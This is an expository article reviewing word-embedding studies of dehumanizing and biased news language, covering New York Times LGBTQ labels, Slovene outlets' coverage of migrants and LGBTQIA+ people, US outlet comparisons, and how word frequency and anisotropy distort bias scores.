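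If reporters were taking "homosexual" out of neutral sentences, the word would be expected to move toward disgust, so its movement in that direction after 2000 is weak evidence that the newspaper's attitude to anyone got worse. The same change in usage does not easily explain the improvement for "gay". Taking over part of the ordinary coverage from "homosexual" should have pulled "gay" toward disgust, yet it moved away. The score for all LGBTQ terms combined is probably the best guide to the coverage as a whole, because swapping one label for another hardly changes it. That score also moved away from both disgust and vermin.

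Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that "homosexual" has become a sign of more dehumanizing attitudes in the speaker, which fits the newspaper's rules well. The words "gay" and "homosexual" mostly refer to the same people, so it would be wrong to conclude that the newspaper came to treat one group called homosexuals worse than another called gays.

### The other measures

Of the study's seven other measures, four concern how favourably the text presents a group, and three concern agency, the ability to control one's own actions and decisions.

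For favourability, the researchers used a dictionary that rates the valence (pleasantness) of 20,000 words from 0 to 1. "Love" has a rating of 1 and "nightmare" one of 0.005. They applied it in three ways:

- *Paragraph valence* is the average rating of the words in the paragraphs that contain a label.
- *Neighbour valence* is the average rating of the 500 words closest to the label's vector.
- *Predicted valence* comes from a regression model that learns to predict the dictionary's ratings from word vectors. The researchers then gave it the vector of the label.

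The fourth measure, *verb perspective*, uses a dictionary of 900 verbs that rates how a writer probably feels about the subject and the object of each verb. In "A attacked B", the attacker gets −0.6 and the victim 0.23. An average of all the words in the sentence would instead count its unpleasantness against the victim too.

A larger dictionary of nearly 2,000 verbs marks whether each verb gives its subject high agency, as "search" does, or low agency, as "wait" does. *Verb agency* is the share of a label's verbs that give it high agency. The other two measures of agency repeat the neighbour and regression methods with ratings of dominance, which run from words like "frail" to words like "powerful".

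| Measure | "Gay" compared with "American" | "Homosexual" compared with "gay" | "Gay" over 30 years | "Homosexual" over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph valence | Not lower | Lower | Rose | Rose |
| Verb perspective | No test reported | Lower | Rose | Fell |
| Neighbour valence | Lower | Lower | Rose | Fell |
| Predicted valence | Lower | Lower | Rose | Rose |
| Verb agency | Lower | Lower | Fell | Fell |
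| Neighbour dominance | Lower | Lower | Rose | No significant change |
| Predicted dominance | Lower | No significant difference | Fell | No significant change |

With the distances from disgust and vermin, there are nine measures, and "homosexual" scores worse than "gay" on eight of them. Six of the nine use the same word vectors, so those six are not independent. But the gap also appears in paragraph valence and both verb measures, which don't use vectors, so it is not an artifact of word2vec.

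The measures agree much less about the comparison with "American". Contrary to what the researchers had expected, paragraphs with LGBTQ terms were not more negative than paragraphs with "American". This result depends on Mendelsohn and colleagues' decision to remove the LGBTQ labels before scoring the paragraphs. With the labels left in, all LGBTQ terms appear in significantly more negative paragraphs than "American" does. They removed the labels because the valence dictionary rates "gay" at 0.388 and "homosexual" at 0.333, compared with 0.561 for "heterosexual" and 0.646 for "person", and these ratings probably reflect the prejudices of the people who rated the words. Removing the labels was clearly right, since otherwise the dictionary's bias would have counted as the newspaper's.

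The LGBTQ labels had lower neighbour valence than "American" in every year. This may be partly because the neighbours of "gay" include unpleasant words like "homophobia" and "discrimination", which describe how other people treat gay people.

None of the text measures is very reliable on individual passages. The subheading "Blessing of Homosexuals" got a paragraph valence of 0.929, and a paragraph reporting that only two of seven people at an event clearly supported gay marriage got 0.777, because "marriage" and "supported" are pleasant words. The verb measure gave a favourable 0.73 to the news that the Constitution does not protect private homosexual relations, because it did not account for the "not". Such errors may partly cancel out in an average over thousands of paragraphs, but this is less likely for "homosexual", which had only 39 usable subject-verb-object combinations in 2015.

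For the verb measures, at least, the size of the changes can be calculated from the slopes. Over the whole period, the perspective score for "gay" rose by about 0.03 on a scale from −0.87 to 0.8, while the score for "American" rose by about 0.003. Agency changed much more. The share of high-agency verbs fell by about 11 percentage points for "gay" and 23 for "homosexual", but by only 4 for all LGBTQ terms together.

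Relabelling could explain why the combined figure fell so much less than the figures for "gay" and "homosexual". In the invented example, both labels declined while the coverage as a whole stayed the same. The third group of labels, such as "lesbian" and "transgender", may also have raised the combined figure. The score for "American" fell significantly too, so some of the decline may come from a general change in the newspaper's choice of verbs, unrelated to LGBTQ people.

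Neighbour dominance, however, indicates that "gay" gained in agency over the same thirty years. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that dominance means power over others, while agency means control over oneself, so the two could move in opposite directions. But predicted dominance, which uses the same vectors and ratings as neighbour dominance, fell for "gay" while neighbour dominance rose (both p < 0.0001).

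In the study's supplement, Mendelsohn and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why the two dominance measures disagree about the gap between "gay" and "homosexual". The differences in neighbour dominance were significant but small, often less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regression model explained only a little more than a third of the variation in the ratings. This probably also explains the opposite trends. I don't think the study shows whether the newspaper gave gay people more agency or less.

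### What human raters thought

No one had checked whether the vector-based measures matched human judgement, so the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested neighbour valence, neighbour dominance, distance from disgust and distance from vermin.

People can't judge a word vector, so the raters read paragraphs instead. For disgust and vermin, the researchers proceeded as follows:

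1. They trained a single model on all thirty years of the newspaper.
2. They gave each paragraph a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, with more weight for distinctive words, and then removed a component that all paragraphs shared.
3. They ranked paragraphs of 15 to 75 words that contained "gay" or "homosexual" by their distance from the concept vector.
4. They sorted the paragraphs at both ends of the ranking by whose view was most prominent: the author's, that of someone the paragraph quotes or paraphrases, or that of someone it only mentions.
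5. They kept the 20 closest and the 20 most distant paragraphs of each kind, which makes 120 for each measure.

They ranked the paragraphs for neighbour valence and neighbour dominance by the ratings of the words in each paragraph that were also neighbours of the LGBTQ terms.

Three workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale and were paid five cents a task. Each question named the person or group whose attitude they were to judge. For example, one question about a woman who had given a speech asked to what extent her party considered gay people disgusting or repulsive.

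Paragraphs close to moral disgust got higher disgust ratings than distant ones (p < 0.0001), and paragraphs close to vermin got higher ratings for seeing gay people as vermin-like (p < 0.0001). Neighbour valence also matched the raters' judgements, but neighbour dominance did not (p = 0.19), which is another reason to distrust the agency results. The researchers suggest that dominance may be a poor stand-in for agency, or that the task was too hard. Raters had to judge what one person thought about another person's capacity to make decisions, and they typically spent 20 to 25 seconds on it.

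Splitting the ratings by viewpoint gave the most informative result. The gap between the two ends of the ranking was largest when workers judged people the paragraph mentioned, smaller for people it quoted, and smallest for the author. For example, one paragraph that ranked as close to disgust describes a speech in which a Ms. Fisher rebuked members of her own party for regarding AIDS as a punishment for immoral behaviour. The disgust is that of the people she was criticizing, and neither she nor the reporter shares it.

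The evaluation supports a narrower claim than "the measures work", for two reasons. First, it used the most extreme paragraphs in the collection. A paragraph whose vector lies very close to moral disgust will often contain words like "disgusting" or "immoral", and a rater who sees them will give it a high rating. The yearly score for "gay" depends on thousands of paragraphs, most of them nowhere near either extreme, and word-embedding tests are supposed to find associations in ordinary text like this.

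Second, the raters judged paragraphs, while the main findings concern words and years. Nobody asked them whether paragraphs from 1990 were more dehumanizing than paragraphs from 2010, or whether paragraphs with "homosexual" were more dehumanizing than those with "gay". A direct test would draw paragraphs at random for each label and period, have people rate them, and compare the average ratings with the yearly distances. If the ratings and distances moved together, the curves would be much more trustworthy.

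### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that their findings may reflect events and the attitudes of people in the news more than the journalists' own views. In a 2020 talk on the study, they listed "disentangling perspectives within text" as a difficulty for all three main methods for measuring negative evaluation.

They also mention forms of dehumanization that counts and vectors of single words don't capture. "The gays" sets a group apart from the speaker more than "gays" does, but a word-embedding test doesn't account for "the". They studied only one American newspaper, so their results can't show whether the trend was the same in other outlets or languages.

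Studying only "gay" and "homosexual" would be harder to defend for more recent years. The columnist Paul (2022) reports that "queer", which the researchers left out, appeared in the *Times* 632 times in 2022 by late October, up from 85 in a full year a decade earlier. She argues that it is increasingly replacing "gay", much as "gay" once replaced "homosexual". If so, the score for "gay" may change simply because writers use "queer" in some sentences where they would once have used "gay".

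## How political leaning and news topics change the scores

A label's score also depends on which events are in the news. In several years, one or two running stories pushed the *New York Times* scores for LGBTQ labels sharply up or down. This complicates comparisons between outlets, because left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers may cover different stories about the same group.

### Events in the New York Times

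Mendelsohn and colleagues looked at years when a label's neighbour valence (how pleasant its nearest words are) was unusually high or low. For each of these years, they listed words that were among the label's 500 nearest neighbours only in that year. These words and some other neighbours point to particular events.

| Year | Change | Some of the neighbours | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | More pleasant words near LGBTQ labels, especially "homosexual" | pledge, civilian, readiness, inclusion | The debate over gay people in the US military |
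| 1999 | Less pleasant words near "gay", "homosexual" and all LGBTQ terms than in almost any other year | wyoming, homicidal, imprisoned, hatred | The murder of Matthew Shepard |
| 2014 | The least pleasant words near "gay" and all LGBTQ terms since 1999 | uganda, mugisha, athletes, winterolympics | Anti-gay laws and attitudes in Uganda and Russia |

In October 1998, attackers beat Matthew Shepard, a gay college student in Wyoming, and left him to die tied to a fence. A man went on trial for the murder a year later. The reports put words like "hatred" near "gay", so 1999 was one of the years when "gay" scored worst, although the newspaper was describing the killers' hatred rather than expressing its own. The same happened in 2014, when the newspaper reported on a Ugandan bill that would have put gay people to death and on Russia's treatment of gay people around the Winter Olympics in Sochi.

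The result for 1993 is stranger, because an argument for excluding gay people probably helped to improve the score for "homosexual". Mendelsohn and colleagues reprint a sentence that reports the military chiefs' argument that letting homosexuals serve openly would hurt morale and therefore "military readiness". "Readiness" is a pleasant word in the valence dictionary, and sentences like this one probably brought it close to "homosexual". Neighbour dominance for "homosexual" also peaked that year, probably because of words like "troops" and "forces".

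The clearest effect of a topic on moral disgust itself came from the decline in AIDS coverage in the late 1980s and early 1990s. AIDS gave hostile speakers an occasion to express disgust. In 1995, for example, the newspaper quoted Senator Jesse Helms, who blamed the disease on gay men's "deliberate, disgusting, revolting conduct". When the coverage shrank, the newspaper probably printed fewer such quotations as well as fewer medical reports. The yearly score can't show how much each change contributed.

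### Slovene outlets sorted by their readers' politics

Comparing outlets over the same years avoids some of these problems, since they all had the same events to report. Caporusso and colleagues compared Slovene news outlets from 2014 to 2020 to see whether those with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers differ in how closely they associate migrants and LGBTQIA+ people with moral disgust.

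The researchers sorted the outlets using a national survey of 1,102 people, who reported what they read and placed themselves on an 11-point left-right scale. An outlet's position is the average position of the people who read it at least once a week. The researchers then chose the three outlets nearest each end of the range and the three nearest the middle.

| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
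| Mladina, Delo, Dnevnik | 24ur.com, Slovenske novice, Siol.net | Reporter, Nova24TV, Demokracija |

About a quarter of the respondents didn't place themselves on the scale, so the positions describe the more politically interested readers. They also describe an outlet's readers rather than its articles, and an outlet could attract left-leaning readers with its culture pages and still print conservative columns.

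The researchers trained a classifier to recognize which of the three groups an article came from. It was right about 88% of the time when its training data included other articles from the same outlets, but only about 46% of the time when it didn't, where guessing would give 33%. The classifier had apparently learned the style of individual outlets more than anything that left-read or right-read outlets have in common. A word2vec model trained on three outlets will also reflect their individual habits, so a difference between two models isn't necessarily a difference between left and right.

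Slovene nouns have grammatical gender, so the researchers could score women and men separately ("migrantka" and "migrant", for example). Their LGBTQIA+ labels are the words for lesbian, gay, homosexual and bisexual, so the results don't cover transgender people. They also included retirees and firefighters as control groups, assuming that Slovenes of all political leanings respect both.

The table gives the cosine similarity between each group and moral disgust. The last column lists the pairs of models for which the researchers found a significant difference.

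| Group | Left | Centre | Right | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, women | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.167 | Left–centre, centre–right |
| Migrants, men | 0.262 | 0.219 | 0.227 | Centre–right |
| Migrants, all | 0.262 | 0.219 | 0.228 | Centre–right |
| LGBTQIA+, women | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.134 | Left–centre, left–right |
| LGBTQIA+, men | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.198 | Left–right |
| LGBTQIA+, all | 0.245 | 0.208 | 0.198 | None |
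| Retirees, women | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.032 | All three |
| Retirees, men | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.096 | None |
| Retirees, all | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.096 | None |
| Firefighters, women | 0.130 | 0.023 | 0.005 | Left–right, centre–right |
| Firefighters, men | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.130 | Left–centre |
| Firefighters, all | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.130 | Left–centre |

There is only weak evidence for a result that Caporusso and colleagues stress, that migrant women and LGBTQIA+ women were closest to moral disgust in the right-wing model. The cosines have that order, but the difference between the left and right models was not significant for migrant women (p = 0.37), nor was the difference between the centre and right models for LGBTQIA+ women (p = 0.83). The difference between left and right for LGBTQIA+ women was significant, but it was only 0.016. For LGBTQIA+ men it was 0.065, about four times as large, and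 they were closer to moral disgust in the left-wing model.

LGBTQIA+ people as a whole scored highest in the left-wing model, although the difference from the right-wing model was not significant (p = 0.26). Caporusso (2024) concludes in her master's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Socially Biased and Dehumanising Discourse*, that the group as a whole, and its men in particular, appear more dehumanized in outlets with left-leaning readers. Few people who know these outlets would expect this result, so either the expectation or the measure is wrong.

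The results for the control groups are a reason to doubt the measure. Seven of the 18 comparisons for migrants and LGBTQIA+ people were significant, and so were seven of the 18 for retirees and firefighters. The overall score for retirees varied by 0.092 between the models, about twice as much as the score for either migrants or LGBTQIA+ people. The researchers later judged retirees a poor control because of prejudice against old people, which may be right but doesn't explain the results for firefighters.

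### What the significance test responds to

The p-values in this study don't match the sizes of the cosine differences. For female firefighters, the left-wing and centre models differ by 0.107 with a p-value of 0.97, while the centre and right-wing models differ by only 0.018 with a p-value of 0.02.

The reason lies in the test, which the researchers designed so that they could compare models without lining up their coordinates. They draw 1,000 random words that occur in both corpora. For each word w, they calculate

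d(w) = cos(w, disgust) − cos(w, group)

This gives 1,000 values for each model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, k, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At this sample size, a k of about 0.06 is enough for p < 0.05.

The cosine between the group and disgust appears nowhere in this calculation, and its influence on the result is small. Write g for the group vector and c for the disgust vector, both scaled to length 1. Then d(w) is the cosine of w with c minus its cosine with g, and the spread of these values depends on the length of c − g, which is

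|c − g| = √(2 − 2 cos(c, g))

When the cosine drops from 0.130 to 0.023, this length grows from 1.32 to 1.40. If the random words point about equally in all directions, the spread of d(w) grows by 6%, which produces a k of about 0.014. Even the largest gaps in the table would give a k below 0.02, far less than the 0.06 required for the test.

The result is significant only if the average of d(w) also shifts. This happens when the group vector or the disgust vector moves closer to words in general, which can have many causes. The test can therefore miss a real change in the association, or give a significant result when the association has hardly changed. The researcher also chooses the number of random words, and with 10,000 of them, much smaller shifts would be significant. Bootstrapping the articles would have tested the cosines directly.

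### Possible reasons for the Slovene results

Caporusso and colleagues note that the scores for women and men sometimes differed significantly between two models when the score for the combined group did not. They attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups vanishes or reverses when the subgroups are combined. But this happened only once, in the comparison of left and right for LGBTQIA+ people. A simpler explanation is that the scores for women and men moved in opposite directions and the result for men was barely significant (p = 0.043), so adding the women's labels to the men's changed the vector slightly and the result was no longer significant.

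Simpson's paradox could matter in another way, though, if the subgroups are news topics. Suppose two outlets each write about gay people in stories about hate speech and in other stories. The figures below are invented.

| Subject | Left-read outlet: share of mentions | Left-read outlet: disgust words per 1,000 | Right-read outlet: share of mentions | Right-read outlet: disgust words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
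| Hate speech | 60% | 10 | 20% | 12 |
| Other news | 40% | 2 | 80% | 3 |
| All mentions | 100% | 6.8 | 100% | 4.8 |

The right-read outlet uses more disgust words per mention on both subjects, but the left-read outlet has the higher total because it writes much more about hate speech. If each outlet divided its mentions equally between the two subjects, the totals would be 6 for the left-read outlet and 7.5 for the right-read one.

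Nobody has published a breakdown by topic to show whether this happened in Slovenia. But another study, which used a different measure on many of the same outlets in the same years, found the opposite ranking. Martinc, Perger and colleagues (2021), in *EMBEDDIA hackathon report*, collected articles on LGBTIQ+ subjects from 23 outlets and used a classifier to label each one negative, neutral or positive. Reporter had the largest share of negative articles, and Nova24TV and Demokracija also had larger shares than the long-established dailies Delo, Dnevnik and Večer. Yet the model trained on Reporter, Nova24TV and Demokracija, the three outlets with right-leaning readers, gave LGBTQIA+ people the lowest disgust score.

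Both results can be correct if the hostility in right-read outlets is political rather than based on disgust. Martinc and colleagues compared how two groups of outlets use particular words and found the largest difference in "globok" ("deep"). Outlets connected to the political right often used it in the phrase "deep state", which the researchers interpret as presenting LGBTIQ+ issues as part of a left-wing agenda. An article that treats gay rights as a plot by politicians puts "gay" near words about parties and power. Such an article may be thoroughly hostile, but it would move the embedding of "gay" away from those of "filthy" and "sinner".

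This explanation is weaker because, as Martinc and colleagues acknowledge, their classifier can't distinguish a negative attitude from a negative event, such as an attack on an activist. Conservative sites didn't always have a larger share of negative articles either. A news site with strong ties to the Roman Catholic Church had the second-smallest share.

Individual outlets may also explain part of the difference. Nova24TV published 844 of the 1,307 LGBTIQ+ articles that Martinc and colleagues found in the three right-read outlets, so the "right-wing" score for gay people could mostly reflect that one outlet. The centre outlets are also unevenly represented. Caporusso and colleagues collected only 30 articles from Slovenske novice for their classifier, but more than 16,000 from each of the other two outlets.

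Another possibility is that the right-wing model learned less from the news. The outlets read by the right supplied the fewest articles, so the group labels in that model may have stayed closest to the pretrained Slovene vectors from which all three models started. Publishing each group's score in those pretrained vectors would show how far training moved the scores in each model, and in which direction.

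The feminine labels scored lower than the masculine ones in all twelve comparisons, but this may just be because the feminine labels are rarer. The masculine plural in Slovene also covers mixed groups, so the "male" labels describe many women too.

### Migrants during two refugee crises

Caporusso's thesis also includes a study of migrants, which she first published with colleagues. It compares 8,556 Slovene articles from August 2015 to April 2016, when many people were fleeing the war in Syria, with 8,470 articles from February 2022 to March 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Because European media had often presented Ukrainians as more welcome than Syrians, she expected less dehumanization in the later period.

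She found the opposite. The cosine between "migrant" and moral disgust rose from −0.036 to 0.033, and the cosine with vermin from 0.064 to 0.100. Because nearly half of the later articles didn't mention Ukraine or Ukrainians, she split the later corpus into paragraphs that mention Ukraine and paragraphs that don't, and trained a model on each.

| Articles or paragraphs | Cosine with moral disgust | Cosine with vermin |
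|---|---|---|
| 2015–16, all | −0.036 | 0.064 |
| 2022–23, all | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 2022–23, paragraphs mentioning Ukraine | 0.038 | 0.162 |
| 2022–23, other paragraphs | 0.068 | 0.056 |

In the paragraphs that mention Ukraine, "migrant" was further from disgust (p < 0.001), as she had expected, but closer to vermin. The difference for vermin is the largest in the table between any two models she compared, though it was not significant (p = 0.16). Her study uses the same anchor test, so that p-value is weak evidence for or against a real difference.

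Caporusso concludes that the Slovene media increasingly dehumanized migrants but spared Ukrainians. The disgust scores fit that conclusion, but the vermin scores don't. Splitting paragraphs by whether they mention Ukraine improves on comparing 2015 with 2022 because it holds the period constant, but it doesn't hold the subject constant. A paragraph that mentions Ukraine may be about the war, and one that doesn't may still be about a Ukrainian family if an earlier paragraph gave their nationality.

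One of the words closest to "migrant" in the Ukraine paragraphs was "žival" ("animal"), which Caporusso calls very dehumanizing. Stories about families who fled with their pets would also bring the two words' vectors close together. She says the relationship between the words needs closer analysis. Reading the sentences that contain both would be a quick way to start.

Her check on a different measure shows that writing about a grim subject can easily be mistaken for hostility. A native speaker read the 20 paragraphs that a word list scored as most negative and the 20 that a neural network scored as most negative. Only nine in the first set and seven in the second were negative about migrants. Others described war, suffering and bad treatment, and expressed sympathy for the people who endured them.

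### American outlets and ready-made vectors

The evidence that political leaning affects word vectors is much stronger for political terms than for words about social groups. Rozado tested seven ready-made embedding models built from different kinds of text, including Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter. The study found no consistent association for sexual orientation, but terms for conservatives were closer to negative words than terms for liberals were in all seven models. Most models also placed African American first names closer to negative words, and terms for Muslims were closer to them than terms for Christians were. Terms for women were mostly closer to positive words than terms for men were.

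Rozado points out that a negative association can invite either pity or blame. Sentiment dictionaries mark both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, for example. To find out which kind applied to conservatives, he took 3,872 pairs of opposites, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent", and looked for the pairs that best matched the line from conservative to liberal. The conservative end matched words for faults, such as "narrowminded", "intolerant" and "uneducated".

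Some of this may come from the nonpolitical senses of "liberal", which can also mean generous or broad-minded. Both of those words turned up at the liberal end. Ready-made vectors combine text from thousands of sources, so we can't tell from them whether left-leaning writers dislike conservatives or whether everyone writes about conservatives this way.

A later study, *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* (Rozado and al-Gharbi, 2021), handles both problems. Rozado and al-Gharbi trained a separate word2vec model for each of 47 American news outlets and measured political leaning along six lines through the embedding space. Some lines ran between words like "conservative" and "liberal". Others ran between the names of Republican and Democratic senators or of right-wing and left-wing journalists, because names avoid the ambiguity of a word like "liberal",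 which can also mean generous.

They then checked where 526 words for good and bad character traits fell on each line. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each associated their own side with the good traits and the other side with the bad ones. The scores correlated at more than 0.7 with human ratings of the outlets' politics. They chose this list from 19 because it matched the human ratings slightly better than the rest, which slightly inflates the correlation, but the other 18 gave similar results.

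This is the best evidence that a model trained on a single outlet can show its leaning, but Rozado and al-Gharbi are cautious about interpreting individual words. The model trained on one prominent left-leaning outlet strongly associated "illegal" with conservatives. The outlet may often have accused conservatives of breaking the law, or it may just have quoted them on illegal immigration. They also note that outlets of all leanings reprint articles from news agencies such as Reuters, which probably makes right-leaning outlets look more moderate than their own writing is.

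There is also no agreed score for neutral coverage. Outlets that people rate as centrist had weaker associations than left-leaning outlets, but in the same direction. This could mean that the centrist outlets lean left, or that one party gave reporters more bad news to report. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how a perfectly neutral newspaper would have covered the same events.

The results are much weaker for prejudice against social groups. Spliethöver and colleagues collected 520,798 articles from another set of 47 American outlets, with about twice as many from liberal outlets as from conservative ones. Based on the psychological literature, they expected conservative text to show more bias against women, African Americans and Muslims. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, using four methods of producing the vectors, two of which build on BERT, a language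 model that produces contextual embeddings. The table shows the conservative score minus the liberal score, which can range from −4 to 4. A positive number fits the expectation.

| Method | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| Vectors trained to ignore word frequency | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BERT with further training on the articles | 0.40 | −0.18 | −0.43 |
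| BERT vectors averaged over the articles | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The choice of method affected the scores more than the politics of the outlets did. For the same conservative articles, the religion score was −0.30 with word2vec and 1.18 with the vectors that ignore frequency. A study that used only word2vec would have reported that liberal outlets are more biased against Muslims.

The word2vec models also failed a basic check of whether their vectors capture ordinary word similarity, so their bias scores are not worth interpreting. Spliethöver and colleagues compared the cosines of word pairs with human judgements of how similar the words are. The correlations were between −0.03 and 0.07, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the averaged BERT vectors. The researchers suspect that they had too little text for word2vec, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. Rozado and al-Gharbi had on average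 a little over 200,000 articles per outlet for 2015 to 2019, fewer than the 285,398 liberal articles that Spliethöver and colleagues used, and their models did about as well on such tests as popular ready-made ones.

Differences in vocabulary between outlets can also distort the scores. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that liberal media may write "immigrant" where conservative media write "alien". A word list that contains only "immigrant" would then miss the harshest passages in the conservative outlets and make their coverage look less hostile than it is. The Slovene studies could have the same problem, because they avoided loaded words for migrants.

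Outlets can differ over long periods too. *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990* (2019) reports that gender associations differed clearly between six national newspapers of different ideologies. Words about sexuality and leisure became more associated with women over these decades, but associations in general shifted toward men, even as more women took jobs. Scores therefore don't simply follow events in the world, because they also depend on what newspapers choose to write about.

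### Separating slant from topic

Comparing two outlets' word vectors can't by itself show whether the outlets describe a group differently or mention it in stories on different topics. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained one model on left-wing outlets and one on right-wing outlets, then compared the contexts of related words to find biased language. A large difference in context may come from slanted wording, but it would also appear if one newspaper had a bigger crime section.

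The most direct remedy is to match articles by event. A researcher would train the models only on events that both outlets covered, with the same number of articles about each event from both. Any remaining difference in scores could not come from the choice of events. The Slovene corpora would suit this, since they come from Event Registry, a service that groups news articles by the event they report. Matching would make the corpus much smaller, though, and small corpora give unstable vectors. It would also discard some evidence of slant, because an outlet that reports every crime by a migrant and none by a citizen is slanted even if each report is fair. The matched and unmatched scores are therefore most useful together, because the gap between them estimates how much of the difference between outlets comes from the selection of stories.

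None of these outlet comparisons matched articles in this way. Spliethöver and colleagues kept every category of news, from politics to sport, to avoid imposing their own selection.

A researcher can also remove quotations before training and see how far the score falls. This is easy if done before the program strips out the quotation marks. It would remove the words of the military chiefs and Senator Helms only where the newspaper quoted them directly, and reporters often paraphrase. Since editors also choose whom to quote, it makes sense to publish the scores both with and without quotations.

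The third approach starts from the score and works back to the articles. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define an article's contribution to a bias score B as

contribution = B(whole corpus) − B(corpus without the article)

An article with a positive contribution raises the score. Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every article, which is impossible for a corpus of a million. Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut for GloVe, which learns its vectors from a table of how often words occur near each other:

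1. Train the model once on the whole corpus.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrences from the table.
3. Estimate how the vectors of the words in the bias test would change, while holding the context vectors fixed.
4. Recalculate the bias score with the changed vectors, and repeat from step 2 for the next article.

The third step is fast because a bias test depends on only a few dozen words, and most articles contain few of them. Brunet and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Its predictions closely matched the results of removing the articles and retraining the embeddings. Removing well under 1% of the newspaper's articles reversed a WEAT result.

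Their method works with any bias score calculated from the vectors, so a researcher could apply it to the cosine between "homosexual" and moral disgust. It would rank the articles, and reading the first few hundred would show whether they express disgust, report other people's disgust or cover an epidemic. For the Slovene outlets, this would show whether the left-wing model's high score for LGBTQIA+ people comes from articles that condemn homophobia.

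The top articles on such a list may account for only part of the score, and the rest may come from thousands of articles that each contribute very little. The shortcut works only with GloVe. Researchers who use word2vec can remove a suspicious batch of articles, such as all those about Matthew Shepard, and retrain the model. They should repeat this with random batches of the same size, since retraining alone changes the score a little.

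## Word frequency and the shape of the vector space

A label's score may also depend on how often the label occurs, regardless of the words around it. In 2014, for example, "gay" appeared in almost 18 times as many *New York Times* paragraphs as "homosexual". If rare and common words tend to occupy different parts of the vector space, this difference in frequency could explain some of the gap between the two labels' scores.

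### A component that all vectors share

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a cosine of

(3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (√13 × √13) = 12/13 = 0.92

The difference between the two vectors is the same as before, but most of each vector now consists of the part they share.

Trained vectors have a shared component too. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.059 for word2vec vectors trained on Google News and 0.192 for a set of GloVe vectors. For GPT-2, a language model that produces contextual embeddings, it was 0.997, so nearly all the vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

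In word2vec, the fake pairs are a likely cause. They lower the ideal dot product of every word vector with every context vector by the same amount, log k. Training can fit this constant by giving all word vectors a common part that points away from the context vectors. This common part probably varies with word frequency, because training adjusts the vectors of frequent words many more times. The vectors of rare words stay closer to their random starting points.

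Zero-centring subtracts the average of all vectors from each vector. If the average is (2, 2), this turns (3, 2) and (2, 3) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mendelsohn and colleagues zero-centred their vectors to reduce "hubness", the tendency of a few words to be near neighbours of many others.

Zero-centring works less well if common and rare words have different shared components. Suppose common words share (4, 4) and rare words share (2, 2). Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so the average will be close to (2, 2). After it is subtracted, the common words still share about (2, 2), so two unrelated common words can still have a cosine of 0.92.

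Whitening also rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Suppose two centred vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, and the standard deviation across the vocabulary is three times as large for the first coordinate as for the second. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. For a vector x, the version that Ono and colleagues use is

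z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together. Whitening shrinks a direction that separates common words from rare ones if the vectors vary a lot along it. But it also shrinks directions that vary a lot because they carry meaning.

### Frequency effects in shuffled text

To isolate the effect of frequency, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context. If frequency had no effect, the average cosine between random pairs of words would be the same however common the words were.

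Words that occurred about 10,000 times or more had high cosines with each other in skip-gram, GloVe and FastText (a method related to word2vec that also uses parts of words). Rare words were more spread out in the skip-gram model. Cosines depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tried.

They also found that the two directions along which skip-gram vectors vary most were closely related to word frequency, in both the real and the shuffled Wikipedia. Zero-centring cannot remove this difference between common and rare words, because it subtracts the same vector from both.

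Frequency can also create a bias score where there is no bias. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored 222,144 words by their average cosine with eight female words minus their average cosine with eight male words. In the real Wikipedia, the most common words leaned male. The same lean appeared when the researchers averaged the scores from five shuffled versions, so it did not depend on what the articles said. The male lean grew with a word's frequency and was large from about 10,000 occurrences upward.

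The researchers suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between male and female words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words may score as male simply because they lie close to other common words. The measure based on co-occurrence counts did not clearly depend on frequency, though its scores were slightly male at all frequencies.

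In another experiment, Valentini, Sosa and their co-authors randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, and retrained the embeddings each time. The remaining sentences were a random sample, so the typical contexts of "he" stayed the same, but many gender scores changed. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". The researchers found similar effects when they varied the frequency of "European" in a test of ethnic associations and of "poor" in a test of wealth.

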